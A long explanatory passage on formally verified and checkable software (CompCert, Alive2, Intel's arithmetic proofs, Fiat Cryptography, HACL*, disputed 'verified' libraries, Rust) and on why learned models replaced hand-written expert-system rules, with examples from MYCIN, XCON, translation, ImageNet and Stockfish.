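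"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other leading free compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 the highest priority, which blocks a release until the bug is fixed. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others, and the commercial ones all did both within a few hours of testing.

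CompCert also had bugs, but the silent miscompilations came from unproved parts. One test program compared −1 with an expression that can only be 0 or 1, and CompCert got the comparison wrong. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which prepared the C code for the proved passes. Two other bugs produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits reserved for it. The proof had relied on a description of the processor that left out the size limit. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into binary code, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

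Leroy extended the proved part of CompCert, partly in response to these reports. By early 2011 the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a miscompilation, although Yang and colleagues had used about six years of processor time on the search. CompCert does fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer places for bugs. That probably doesn't fully explain the result, since Csmith found four bugs in GCC and nineteen in LLVM that appeared even with optimisation switched off. Csmith's tests had gaps, however, such as programs that use fractional numbers or text.

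Bugs found since then fit the same pattern. Monniaux and Six list fifteen items in CompCert's trusted base, from Rocq to the assembler. In the recent bugs they mention, CompCert printed one rarely used instruction incorrectly, and the formal descriptions of two others omitted certain registers that those instructions overwrite.

### How much speed CompCert gives up

GCC has optimisation levels from 0 (none) to 3. On PowerPC and ARM processors, Leroy and colleagues found that CompCert's code ran at least twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. It was about 10 percent slower than GCC's code at level 1, 15 percent slower at level 2 and 20 percent slower at level 3. On 32-bit Intel processors, which have few registers, it was about 20 percent slower at level 1.

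Much of the performance gap came from loops, which CompCert hardly optimised. If a calculation gives the same result every time round a loop, a good compiler does it once, before the loop starts. Proving this optimisation directly requires complicated arguments about the whole run of the program. Monniaux and Six instead combined two simple passes. The first puts a copy of the loop's first round before the loop, and a verified checker confirms that the copy is faithful. The second, common subexpression elimination, removes calculations in the loop that repeat those in the copied round. Their elimination pass is about 2,700 lines long, plus 1,500 for a supporting library, while an earlier and more general extension of CompCert is about 53,000.

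The table gives results on four processors. The savings are relative to CompCert without the new passes, and the last two columns compare the improved CompCert with GCC at optimization level 2.

| Processor | Running time saved by the new passes | Average remaining gap | Range across test programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalray KV3 | 11% | 8% slower | 13% faster to 88% slower |
| ARM Cortex-A53 | 16% | 10% slower | 23% faster to 87% slower |
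| Intel Xeon | 21% | 21% slower | 3% faster to 189% slower |
| RISC-V Rocket | 10% | 29% slower | equal to 184% slower |

These tests used different programs and processors from Leroy's, so the two sets of figures do not show exactly how far the gap narrowed. Monniaux and Six also made their improvements in their own version of CompCert, not the official one. Even that version would be unacceptably slow for a developer whose program resembles one of the worst cases.

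### Customers who had switched optimisation off

Makers of flight-control software have to examine their compiler's output, although Maurer argued in the 1979 debate over program proof that nobody reads such output. An Airbus flight-control program can run to a million lines, and another program generates most of them from diagrams. Engineers have to produce and verify a new version in a few days, so they can't inspect all the machine code each time. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues explain how Airbus dealt with this in *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*. The diagrams use a limited set of symbols, such as an addition or a filter. With optimisation switched off, the compiler translates each symbol into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. Engineers verify those patterns once, and afterwards they only have to confirm that the output contains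 nothing else.

The resulting code is slow. To add two numbers, it loads both from memory, adds them and stores the result, even if the next symbol uses that result immediately. CompCert keeps the numbers in registers where it can, so only the addition remains.

Airbus measured CompCert's effect on worst-case execution time, because flight-control software has to meet fixed deadlines. On about 2,500 files, CompCert lowered the bound on this time by 12.0 percent compared with the unoptimised output of Airbus's usual compiler. The usual compiler lowered it by 18.4 percent with all its optimisations switched on, but Airbus could not use it that way because its engineers had no means of verifying the optimised code. Airbus's practical choice was therefore between CompCert and the slower, unoptimised code.

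A follow-up study, *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012), covered about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight-control program. It found that the average bound per task fell by 10.6 percent, but the slowest modules improved by only 3.8 percent because many of them spend most of their time waiting for hardware. Leroy co-wrote both Airbus studies.

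The tool that computes the timing bound sometimes needs hints, such as that a certain register holds a number between 0 and 9. Without the fixed patterns, engineers no longer knew exactly which instruction each hint belonged to. Leroy's team therefore added a way to write hints in the C code. CompCert's proof treats a hint as if it printed the variable's value, so the theorem guarantees that the hint ends up at the right place and refers to the right register. The hint adds no instructions to the compiled program.

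MTU, a German engine maker, had a similar reason to switch. It builds the diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear power plants, and it had compiled their control software without optimisation, partly to reduce the risk of compiler errors. New bugs in its old compiler still turned up occasionally, and MTU had to investigate each one and sometimes change its code. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* that switching to CompCert lowered the bound on total processor load by about 28 percent and the maximum size of the stack, a part of memory that holds temporary data, by about 40 percent. Several of them work for MTU or for AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, but the improvement is what one would expect from switching to optimised code.

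MTU supplemented the theorem with other checks. Because the theorem gives little protection to programs with undefined behaviour, the company used the analysis tool Astrée to show that its code had none. Another tool, Valex, compared the final binary with CompCert's output to catch assembler errors. MTU used conventional tests for the remaining unproved steps. It had to make only one related change to its source code, partly because its programmers already kept to a small, simple subset of C.

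CompCert took longer to reach aviation. In March 2026, its developers announced that it had qualified for use on a computer in the ATR 42 and 72, two regional aircraft. For the first time, a developer of critical flight software could count the choice of compiler as evidence under DO-178C, the main standard for such software. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that proofs about the source code can now replace some of the tests on the machine code. AbsInt did the qualification work with guidance from Airbus, about fifteen years after Airbus's first measurements.

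### Why most programmers stayed with GCC and LLVM

Most programmers had never switched optimisation off, so CompCert gave them slower code. According to Monniaux and Six, even seL4, an operating-system kernel whose code researchers had proved correct, was too slow when compiled with CompCert. Another team instead proved that GCC's output for seL4 agreed with the source code. The kernel has only about 10,000 lines, and nobody has used the method on another program, so Monniaux and Six suspect that applying it elsewhere would take a lot of work.

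Ordinary software also has less to gain from a correct compiler. Leroy and colleagues acknowledge that outside critical systems, a program's own bugs usually do more harm than the compiler's. GCC and LLVM have so many users that their developers hear about serious bugs and fix them, much as Hoare described for other large programs. When Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through successive versions of both compilers, the crash rate fell at least a thousandfold from the worst version to the best. Licensing may also have discouraged some users. AbsInt lets researchers use CompCert for free but sells licences for commercial work, whereas GCC and LLVM cost nothing.

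Proving GCC or LLVM correct is not a realistic alternative. Lopes and Regehr, in *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, write that it is too hard to recover the underlying algorithms from so much low-level code. In their view, one can either write a new compiler designed for proof, as Leroy did, or keep the existing one and accept a weaker kind of checking. They chose the second option and helped to build Alive2, a tool that checks LLVM's optimisations one run at a time.

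Alive2 compares a function before and after LLVM has optimised it. *Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, describes how the tool either proves that the new version does only what the old one allowed or produces an input for which it does not. LLVM may, for example, replace the test "x + 1 is greater than x" with "true", even though the two differ if x is the largest integer the machine can hold. Adding 1 to that integer is undefined behaviour in C, so the change is legitimate. A tool that ignored this rule would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

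Alive2 runs automatically, but it guarantees less than CompCert's theorem. It has time and memory limits and follows loops for only a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss a bug that appears later (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021). A successful check also covers only the function it examined, not everything LLVM might compile. Even so, within a few years Alive2 had exposed more than 50 miscompilations in LLVM, whose developers came to use it daily. While extending it to optimisations that affect memory, Lee, Kim and colleagues also found places where LLVM's code disagreed with the official description of its internal language, and they corrected both (*An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model*).

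## Where did checkable designs win on the open market?

CompCert's users were makers of aircraft and of generators for nuclear plants, who have to satisfy regulators. Intel proved that its processors calculate correctly, and Google put code proved correct into its web browser, though no regulator required either company to do so. Neither had to offer a slower product. Google has also moved much of its new phone software to Rust, a programming language whose compiler checks a weaker property of every program.

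### The Pentium division bug

In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed that his computer divided 1 by 824,633,702,441 incorrectly. It had a Pentium, a processor Intel had released the year before. Two other Pentiums gave the same wrong answer, but older computers did not. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, traced the fault by examining the chip under a microscope.

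When dividing, Intel's 486 processor worked out one binary digit of the answer at a time. Its successor, the Pentium, worked out two, using a method that tolerates wrong guesses because later digits can be negative. Suppose you divide 87 by 3 and guess 3 for the tens digit. Thirty threes are 90, which is 3 more than 87, so the next digit is −1 and the answer is 30 − 1 = 29. Since each guess only has to be close, the Pentium could look it up in a table of 2,048 entries.

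Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0, and later digits could not correct an error that large. Only about one in nine billion random divisions reached one of these entries. Intel blamed a script that had left out five entries. Shirriff found sixteen missing, eleven of them harmless, and their pattern suggests that someone miscalculated the edge of the table.

Intel had found the error in testing in May 1994, but thought it trivial and estimated that a typical user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. Shirriff mostly agrees. But customers could easily reproduce the error at home, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. A software update could not correct the chips Intel had already sold. In December, Intel offered every customer a replacement, which cost it $475 million.

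The corrected table was no slower. Intel put a 2 in the five faulty entries and in every unused one, which made the pattern more regular and cut the table's circuitry by about a third.

### Proof in place of tests at Intel

Formal verification of arithmetic has been a focus at Intel ever since, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). Testing cannot cover every case, because an instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2<sup>160</sup> possible inputs. Intel's engineers use symbolic simulation, which runs a model of the circuit on letters instead of numbers. For a circuit that adds two binary digits, a and b, one symbolic run covers all four cases that an ordinary simulation would have to run separately. It produces the formula "exactly one of a and b is 1" for the sum wire and "both are 1" for the carry wire. The tool then compares these formulas with the specification. For division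 the formulas grow too large, so engineers prove the steps of the algorithm separately.

For years Intel used formal verification on top of its usual tests, and the extra work seemed to bring too little benefit for the effort. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) explains that diligent testing finds most of the bugs and gets the credit. The remaining bugs occur in obscure cases that only a very thorough proof will cover.

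For the Core i7, Intel used proofs to replace much of the testing of the execution cluster, the part of the processor that does the calculations. The cluster carries out more than 2,700 kinds of basic operation. Engineers still ran simple tests early on, but they dropped the most laborious kind, in which they list every interesting situation and generate random inputs until they have hit nearly all of them. The proofs took about twenty person-years, and the team was about the size of a normal testing team or slightly larger.

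Three bugs in the cluster reached manufactured chips and Intel had to fix them before full production, but every other cluster had more. Tests of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Three of these five bugs got through because the specification was wrong or incomplete, and two because the engineers had not finished the relevant proofs in time. The comparison with other clusters is not quite fair, because Kaivola and colleagues were judging their own work and execution units suit symbolic simulation unusually well. Still, it does show that proof could compete with testing on cost and schedule.

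Intel's circuit designers optimised their code until it was often "almost wrong", in Kaivola and colleagues' phrase, and did not have to make it easier to prove correct. The Core i7, for example, saves power by stopping the clock in idle parts of the circuit, so the verifiers had to find and prove a roughly 800-part statement of what stays true from one clock cycle to the next. The verifiers have kept up since then. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes comprehensive proof of execution units as standard in virtually all Intel Core projects.

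### Fast cryptographic code from a specification

When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website agree on a secret key, usually by doing arithmetic on numbers about 255 bits long. After each multiplication, they keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number. Programmers choose primes that let them avoid the division. A similar shortcut works for 99 in decimal. Because 100 leaves a remainder of 1, you can find the remainder of 1,234 by adding 12 and 34 to get 46. Curve25519, one of the two most common systems, uses the prime 2<sup>255</sup> − 19, so a program can multiply everything above the 255th bit by 19 and add the result to the rest.

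A 64-bit processor can't hold such a number in one piece, so fast programs split it into five pieces of 51 bits. A different prime or processor needs a different split, and experts used to write each version by hand. They sometimes forgot to carry a digit from one piece to the next, a mistake that can produce wrong answers so rarely that tests miss it.

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology automated this work in a project named Fiat Cryptography. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2019), in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, write each algorithm once, for any number of pieces, and prove it correct in Rocq. For addition, the theorem is

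value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b).

At this stage the pieces are mathematical integers with no size limit, the same simplification that hid the error in Bentley's binary search. Here a later step deals with it. Once a user chooses a prime and a processor, a compiler specialises the algorithm. If every number has three pieces, addition turns into three lines:

n₁ = a₁ + b₁  
n₂ = a₂ + b₂  
n₃ = a₃ + b₃

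The compiler then works out how large each result can get. If a₁ and b₁ can both be as large as 2<sup>31</sup>, their sum can reach 2<sup>32</sup>, which is just too large for a 32-bit variable, so n₁ gets 64 bits. If a₂ can be as large as 2<sup>31</sup> but b₂ only 2<sup>30</sup>, n₂ fits in 32 bits. The team also proved the compiler's steps correct. The output uses only operations that normally take the same time whatever the numbers are, so that an attacker cannot learn the key by timing them.

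An ordinary C compiler does the final translation, so the compiler still has to be trusted. When the team first ran its code for P-256, the other common system, the answers were wrong because GCC had miscompiled the code.

An updated version of the paper (2020) compares Fiat's code with its best rivals at the main Curve25519 calculation on one Intel processor. The table mentions assembly language, which lets a programmer choose every machine instruction.

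| Implementation | How programmers produced it | Processor cycles |
|---|---|---|
| OLHFR | Assembly written by hand | 121,444 |
| amd64-64 | Assembly written by hand | 151,586 |
| Fiat Cryptography | C generated from a proved algorithm | 152,195 |
| sandy2x | Assembly written by hand | 154,313 |
| HACL* | C generated from a proved program | 154,982 |
| curve25519-donna | C written by hand | 168,502 |

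Fiat's code needed about 10 percent fewer cycles than the best handwritten C and 25 percent more than the fastest assembly. The gap with assembly was wider for P-256, where a basic operation took 1,143 cycles in Fiat's code, 1,151 in handwritten C and about 550 in the best assembly.

An early version of Fiat was fast enough for the maintainers of BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Google's Chrome browser, to adopt it for Curve25519. They later wanted to speed up some operations with lookup tables. They had not thought it worth changing their old assembly code and reviewing the result, but with Fiat they could generate a new version without consulting Fiat's developers. It ran more than twice as fast as the code it replaced. For P-256, they kept the assembly as an option for servers, where speed matters most and engineers can install a correction quickly. Slides titled *Fiat Cryptography*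 estimate that probably over 95 percent of browsers' secure connections now run the project's code.

Since 2017, Firefox has included some code from a different proved library, HACL*. Researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote the library in F*, a language designed for proofs, and a tool translates it into C, so Mozilla could review and test it like any other C code. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), by one of the library's developers, describes its record over nine years. The developers twice found errors in their specifications. More often, users found errors in the unproved C code that connects the library to particular machines. That code is about 1,800 lines long, compared with the 135,000 lines produced from the proved part.

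Amazon's s2n-bignum library is written in assembly, and its engineers prove the finished machine code correct. Assembly is hard to review, so without a proof a careful maintainer might well refuse a clever change. The engineers rearranged the library's instructions to suit Amazon's Graviton2 processor and proved the new code correct. They reported that the processor could then produce 33 to 94 percent more signatures per second with RSA, an older cryptographic method, depending on key length. s2n-bignum also inspired Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library that AI models wrote in assembly and proved correct in Lean. Its developers say that proof lets them make the assembly as sophisticated as they like.

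### Faults in libraries sold as verified

Bhargavan also works at Cryspen, which maintains libcrux, a cryptographic library written partly in Rust. Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen faults in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, audits cryptographic code and so has some interest in finding faults.

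Nine of the thirteen were in code that nobody had proved correct. One, which came to light in late 2025, gave wrong results on some processors and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was in hpke-rs, where a 32-bit counter could silently return to zero, making the library reuse a number it must never use twice. With a common type of encryption, this reuse lets an attacker forge messages.

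The other four faults were in the specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, describes three of them, all concerning ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. One formula in the specification used the wrong rounding constant and in one case turned 0 into 832. The running code did this calculation correctly, so any proof that it matched the specification should have failed. But the developers had set the proof checker to accept that part without checking it. Elsewhere, a proof assumed that numbers up to 4,095 fit into a single bit. The checker did not catch this error because the project's default settings skipped slow proofs. Cryspen's documentation still listed the file as fully verified.

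Symbolic Software published its first findings in February 2026, and Bhargavan's article answered them a week later. He acknowledged two bugs in unproved parts, one of them his own, and said that Cryspen was making its documentation more precise. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software took this as an invitation to look, and published these three errors the same day. Both sides have a point, since the errors in the ML-KEM specification had not made the program calculate wrongly, but a customer who read "verified" had no way of knowing that nobody had run the proof. Symbolic Software also complains that Cryspen blocked its account and rejected its corrections, then adopted them under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity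 Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side.

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified code, but also found that the two projects differed greatly in how well they documented what they had proved and whether they routinely ran their proofs. These failures take less work to prevent than a wrong specification, since a company only has to run the checker and publish what it skipped.

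### Rust and memory safety

Most programmers will never write a specification, but Rust's compiler still checks that their programs don't use a piece of memory after handing it back to the system. A C program can do this by mistake. By then the memory may hold something else, and an attacker who controls the new contents can sometimes take over the program.

Rust prevents this with a rule that every value has exactly one owner.

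```
let a = String::from("hello");
let b = a;
println!("{}", a);
```

The first line creates a piece of text owned by a. The second transfers it to b. The compiler rejects the third line because a no longer owns anything. When b goes out of scope, the program releases the memory, and no other variable can still depend on it. A function can also borrow a value without owning it. The compiler checks that the borrow ends before the owner goes out of scope, and that nothing changes the value while other code is reading it.

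Earlier safe languages, such as Java, solved the problem while the program was running. A garbage collector periodically searches memory for data the program can no longer reach and frees it. This takes time and extra memory and can interrupt the program at a bad moment, so programmers went on writing operating systems and browsers in C and C++. Rust's compiler checks the program before it runs, and the finished program needs no collector. It still checks at run time that a position in an array exists, but this usually slows it down very little. The main drawback is that programmers have to learn the rules and sometimes reorganise a correct program because the compiler cannot verify that it is safe.

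Google's Android is the best-known example of what memory-safe languages achieve. In 2019, memory errors accounted for 76 percent of Android's security vulnerabilities. Google began writing more of its new code in Rust and other safe languages, while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory errors' share of vulnerabilities fell to 24 percent in 2024 and below 20 percent in 2025. Google also reported in 2025 that it had found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. Its historical figure for C and C++ was about a thousand per million lines. The comparison somewhat favors Rust because people have had many more years to find errors in the older code, but age alone cannot explain a difference of several thousandfold. Google's engineers also had to withdraw changes to Rust code about a quarter as often as changes to C++,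 which suggests that the compiler's strictness did not slow them down overall.

Rust's guarantee is much weaker than CompCert's or Fiat's. A Rust program can be memory-safe and still compute the wrong answer, as the counter in hpke-rs showed. In November 2026 RustSec, a public list of flaws in Rust libraries, recorded an arithmetic bug in a Curve25519 library, the type of error that Fiat's proofs rule out. Programmers can also mark code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for some of the safety rules themselves, which adds that code to the trusted base.

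### What the winners had in common

In all three cases engineers could briefly state what they wanted, and that specification stayed the same for years. Division has one right answer, and the prime behind Curve25519 will not change. Rust's rules are the same for every program, so programmers don't have to write a specification for each one. Intel's execution cluster fits this description least well, because many of its internal operations lacked precise documentation, and wrong specifications accounted for most of the bugs its verifiers missed.

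Buyers also gave up little or no speed. Where the checkable code remained much slower, as it did for P-256 on servers, Google kept the faster assembly available.

The makers bore much of the cost of failure themselves. Intel had to replace its chips, Google has to patch Chrome or Android whenever someone finds a security hole, and Amazon runs its cryptographic code on its own servers. Each company could save money by preventing errors, even if no customer asked for a proof.

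## Why did learned models replace hand-written rules?

Intel's engineers could write down what correct division means, but nobody can do the same for a correct diagnosis or a good translation. In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers tried instead to write down what human experts know. The resulting programs, called expert systems, consist mainly of if-then rules that a person can read.

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in the early 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects a decade of work on it. The opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides an expert system into a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. Under one of MYCIN's rules, if an organism is rod-shaped, does not keep the dye in a standard laboratory stain,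 and grows without oxygen, there is some evidence that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN mostly worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could lead to an identification and then checked whether their conditions held, which might require further rules. When no rule could settle a condition, it prompted the doctor for the answer. The doctor could also ask to see the chain of rules behind any piece of advice.

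MYCIN gave good advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan, Bennett and colleagues, 1979), eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had proposed them. They found MYCIN's treatment acceptable 65 percent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty.

### Readable rules, unpredictable rule sets

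Experts rarely have their knowledge ready in the form of rules. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, built a working prototype of MYCIN early so that the two specialists advising the project could see at each meeting what followed from the rules they had already stated, and correct them. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, attributes MYCIN's success above all to its flexibility, because its developers could revise the rules fairly easily.

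MYCIN had only a few hundred rules, though, and even these could interact in ways that were hard to foresee. Most medical rules hold only some of the time, so each one came with a certainty factor, a number expressing how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths x and y, MYCIN combined them as

x + y(1 − x).

Two rules with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to give 0.8. This is reasonable when the two pieces of evidence are independent. But suppose one rule relies on a patient's fever and the other on sweating that the fever causes. The sweating adds almost no evidence, yet the total still rises from 0.6 to 0.8. A programmer could weaken the second rule, but then it would be too weak for a patient who sweats without a fever.

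In the 1980s, David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, also at Stanford, called this problem a lack of semantic modularity. Rules are syntactically modular because a programmer can add or delete one without editing the rest. They are semantically modular only if each rule means the same thing whatever other rules are present. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, Heckerman and Horvitz argued that this is rarely true of rules for uncertain reasoning. A doctor could therefore read and approve every rule in MYCIN and still not know what conclusions the rules would produce together.

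Large rule sets were hard to manage even when they didn't have to handle uncertainty. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system named XCON to check orders for VAX computers. XCON added missing parts and drew diagrams of how the ninety or so components fitted together. Digital had failed three times to automate this with conventional programming. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that the first prototype had about 750 rules in 1980, and that the system grew to about 3,500 over more than fifty person-years. Roughly half of the added rules refined what the system already did. Most of the others dealt with new computer models, and the rest with new tasks such as laying out cables. Digital's staff sometimes had to redesign a whole set of rules because of interactions with earlier ones.

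By 1987 Digital's XCON system had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) describes its performance as satisfactory but says the system was becoming harder to change. Digital developed a new rule language and began rewriting XCON in it.

XCON configured over 97 percent of VAX-11 orders, and Bobrow and colleagues thought its high maintenance cost was well justified. It did not lose out to a learned model. A manufacturer can state exactly which parts fit together, and later configuration programs also used hand-written knowledge, though they organised it differently.

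Engineers could read each rule in an expert system, but they often could not analyze the system as a whole. Large rule sets were already hard to predict, so engineers in other fields gave up little predictability when they replaced hand-written rules with learned models.

### Speech, translation and images

Learned models took over first in tasks that people do well without being able to explain how. Early speech recognisers relied heavily on linguists' rules about sounds and grammar. In the 1970s, researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University began using hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of hidden states, such as the parts of a vowel. Each state has a probability of leading to each other state and of producing each sound. A program estimates these probabilities from recordings, so linguists don't have to supply them. Hidden Markov models had become the standard method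 by the end of the 1980s.

Neural networks then replaced part of that method. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), Hinton, Deng and colleagues compared the older design, which described each sound with a set of bell curves fitted to data, with a newer one that used a neural network. After training on the same 309 hours of telephone conversations, the older system got 27.4 percent of words wrong in one test and the newer one 18.5 percent. The older design needed more than 2,000 hours of recordings to do as well. Both designs were learned models, so this comparison does not test hand-written rules, but it does show that even a learned model can be less accurate because of a simplifying assumption its designers built in.

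In 2005 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested a rule-based translation system and a learned one on news articles. The rule-based system was Systran, a commercial product developed since the late 1960s, which used dictionaries and grammatical rules written by linguists. The learned system was Google's, which used millions of translated sentences to estimate which phrases correspond. The institute scored both with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. From Arabic into English, Google scored 0.51 and Systran 0.11. From Chinese, the scores were 0.35 and 0.15. Google had been using Systran for most languages on its website, and switched to its own system in 2007.

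The gap in quality was probably smaller than these scores suggest. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) found that BLEU greatly underrated a rule-based system relative to human judgments. A rule-based translation may be correct but use different words from the reference, while a statistical system tends to pick the phrases that human translators use most.

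The best-known comparison for images is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories. A program could make five guesses per picture, and it counted as an error if none was right. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won with a neural network design later known as AlexNet. Their error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Their entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, some of which had trained on extra pictures, but a single network trained without the extra pictures still had an error rate of 18.2 percent.

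The runner-up also learned from data, but only in its last stage, where it learned to classify features that researchers had designed, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch of a picture. AlexNet learned the features as well. It had about 60 million weights, and training it on 1.2 million labelled pictures took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

### Two designs in one chess program

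These comparisons are between whole systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from replacing hand-written knowledge. Chess gives a cleaner test. For three years, Stockfish, a free program that has long been among the strongest in the world, contained both a hand-written and a learned way of scoring positions, and could use either in the same search.

A chess program can't follow most positions to the end of the game, so it looks a number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. Alpha-beta search does this while skipping moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the program has found a move that leaves White one pawn ahead. If Black can answer the next move it considers for White by winning two pawns, the program can ignore Black's other replies, because White will not choose that move.

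The hand-written evaluation scored a position by adding up terms that chess players would recognise. It counted the pieces, then adjusted for features such as space and passed pawns, which are pawns that no enemy pawn can stop. Programmers chose the terms and tuned their weights by having versions of the program play each other thousands of times on volunteers' computers.

The network takes only the positions of the pieces as input. *Stockfish NNUE*, a page from the Chessprogramming wiki, describes the 2020 version. The first layer has two halves, one for each king. Each half has 41,024 inputs, nearly all of which stand for a combination such as "the white king is on g1 and there is a black knight on f5". An input is 1 if the combination is present and 0 otherwise. Each input has its own list of 256 weights, and the program adds together the lists for the inputs that equal 1. This gives 256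 numbers for each king, or 512 in all. These pass through two layers of 32 neurons each, and a final neuron turns the result into a single score.

The first layer contains about 10.5 million weights, more than 99 percent of the total, but using it takes little computation. When a knight moves, only one input in each half changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The program subtracts one list of weights, adds another, and keeps the rest of the sum. It recalculates a whole half only when a king moves. Yu Nasu invented this method in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and named the design an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE.

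Developers trained the network on millions of positions, each scored by a program that looked several moves ahead. The network learned to estimate the result of such a search from the board alone.

Stockfish's developers added the network in August 2020 and tested it against the hand-written evaluation. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63 percent of the available points, a gain of about 93 on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength. In 40,000 longer games on eight processor threads, the gain was about 89 Elo. The network roughly halved the search speed, but its better evaluations more than made up for examining fewer positions.

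Stockfish 12, the first release with a neural network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 11. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* puts the difference at about 130 Elo points, but this includes the effect of other improvements.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers started using the hand-written evaluation only when one side was far ahead in material, where speed mattered more than precision. This added about 20 Elo points. They left the old code unchanged for five releases while the networks improved. By the time they deleted it in July 2023, Stockfish was about 250 Elo points weaker with only the hand-written evaluation than with the network, according to a copy of the program's documentation on Lichess, a chess website. At that difference, the stronger version would score about 81 percent against the weaker one.

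NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces the developers' reasons for the deletion. The code made up about a quarter of Stockfish, and they saw little need to keep maintaining it. They had hoped it might supply ideas for the network or the search, but it had not. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened Stockfish by between 1.7 and 2.4 points.

Some users missed the classical evaluation. In the TalkChess forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one user argued that players could learn from its separate scores for passed pawns or space, and reported that many grandmasters agreed. Another replied that the maintainers had made a judgement call about a large amount of code. The tests measured only playing strength, not whether the scores helped players learn. Even the classical evaluation was only partly analyzable. Its programmers could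 say what each term meant, but they had to run thousands of games to find out whether changing one would help.

The explicit search stayed, and programmers still refine it by hand. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, can search more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware. Human chess knowledge has also returned through the inputs people choose for the network, although training determines how much each one counts. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, added inputs for pairs of pawns. In Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the hand-written evaluation code, a second, smaller network took over the quick scoring of one-sided positions. Version 19 dropped that network because the engine had played some positions badly with it.

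### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. In his account, researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress eventually stalls. Then someone overtakes them with a simple method that improves as computers get cheaper. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods of this kind.

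The lesson is bitter for anyone who wants to understand these systems, because the knowledge researchers put in by hand is usually the part people can read. But Sutton did not reject everything explicit, since he counted search, which is a written procedure, among the methods that succeeded.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that people had moved their ingenuity to other parts of the system. Designers know that a cat in the corner of a picture looks like a cat in the middle, so they usually build image-recognition networks to apply the same small set of weights to every part of the picture. The network therefore does not have to learn this. People also choose the network's structure for each task and collect and label its training data. Brooks added that large networks use a great deal of power and that computers were no longer getting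 cheaper as quickly as before.

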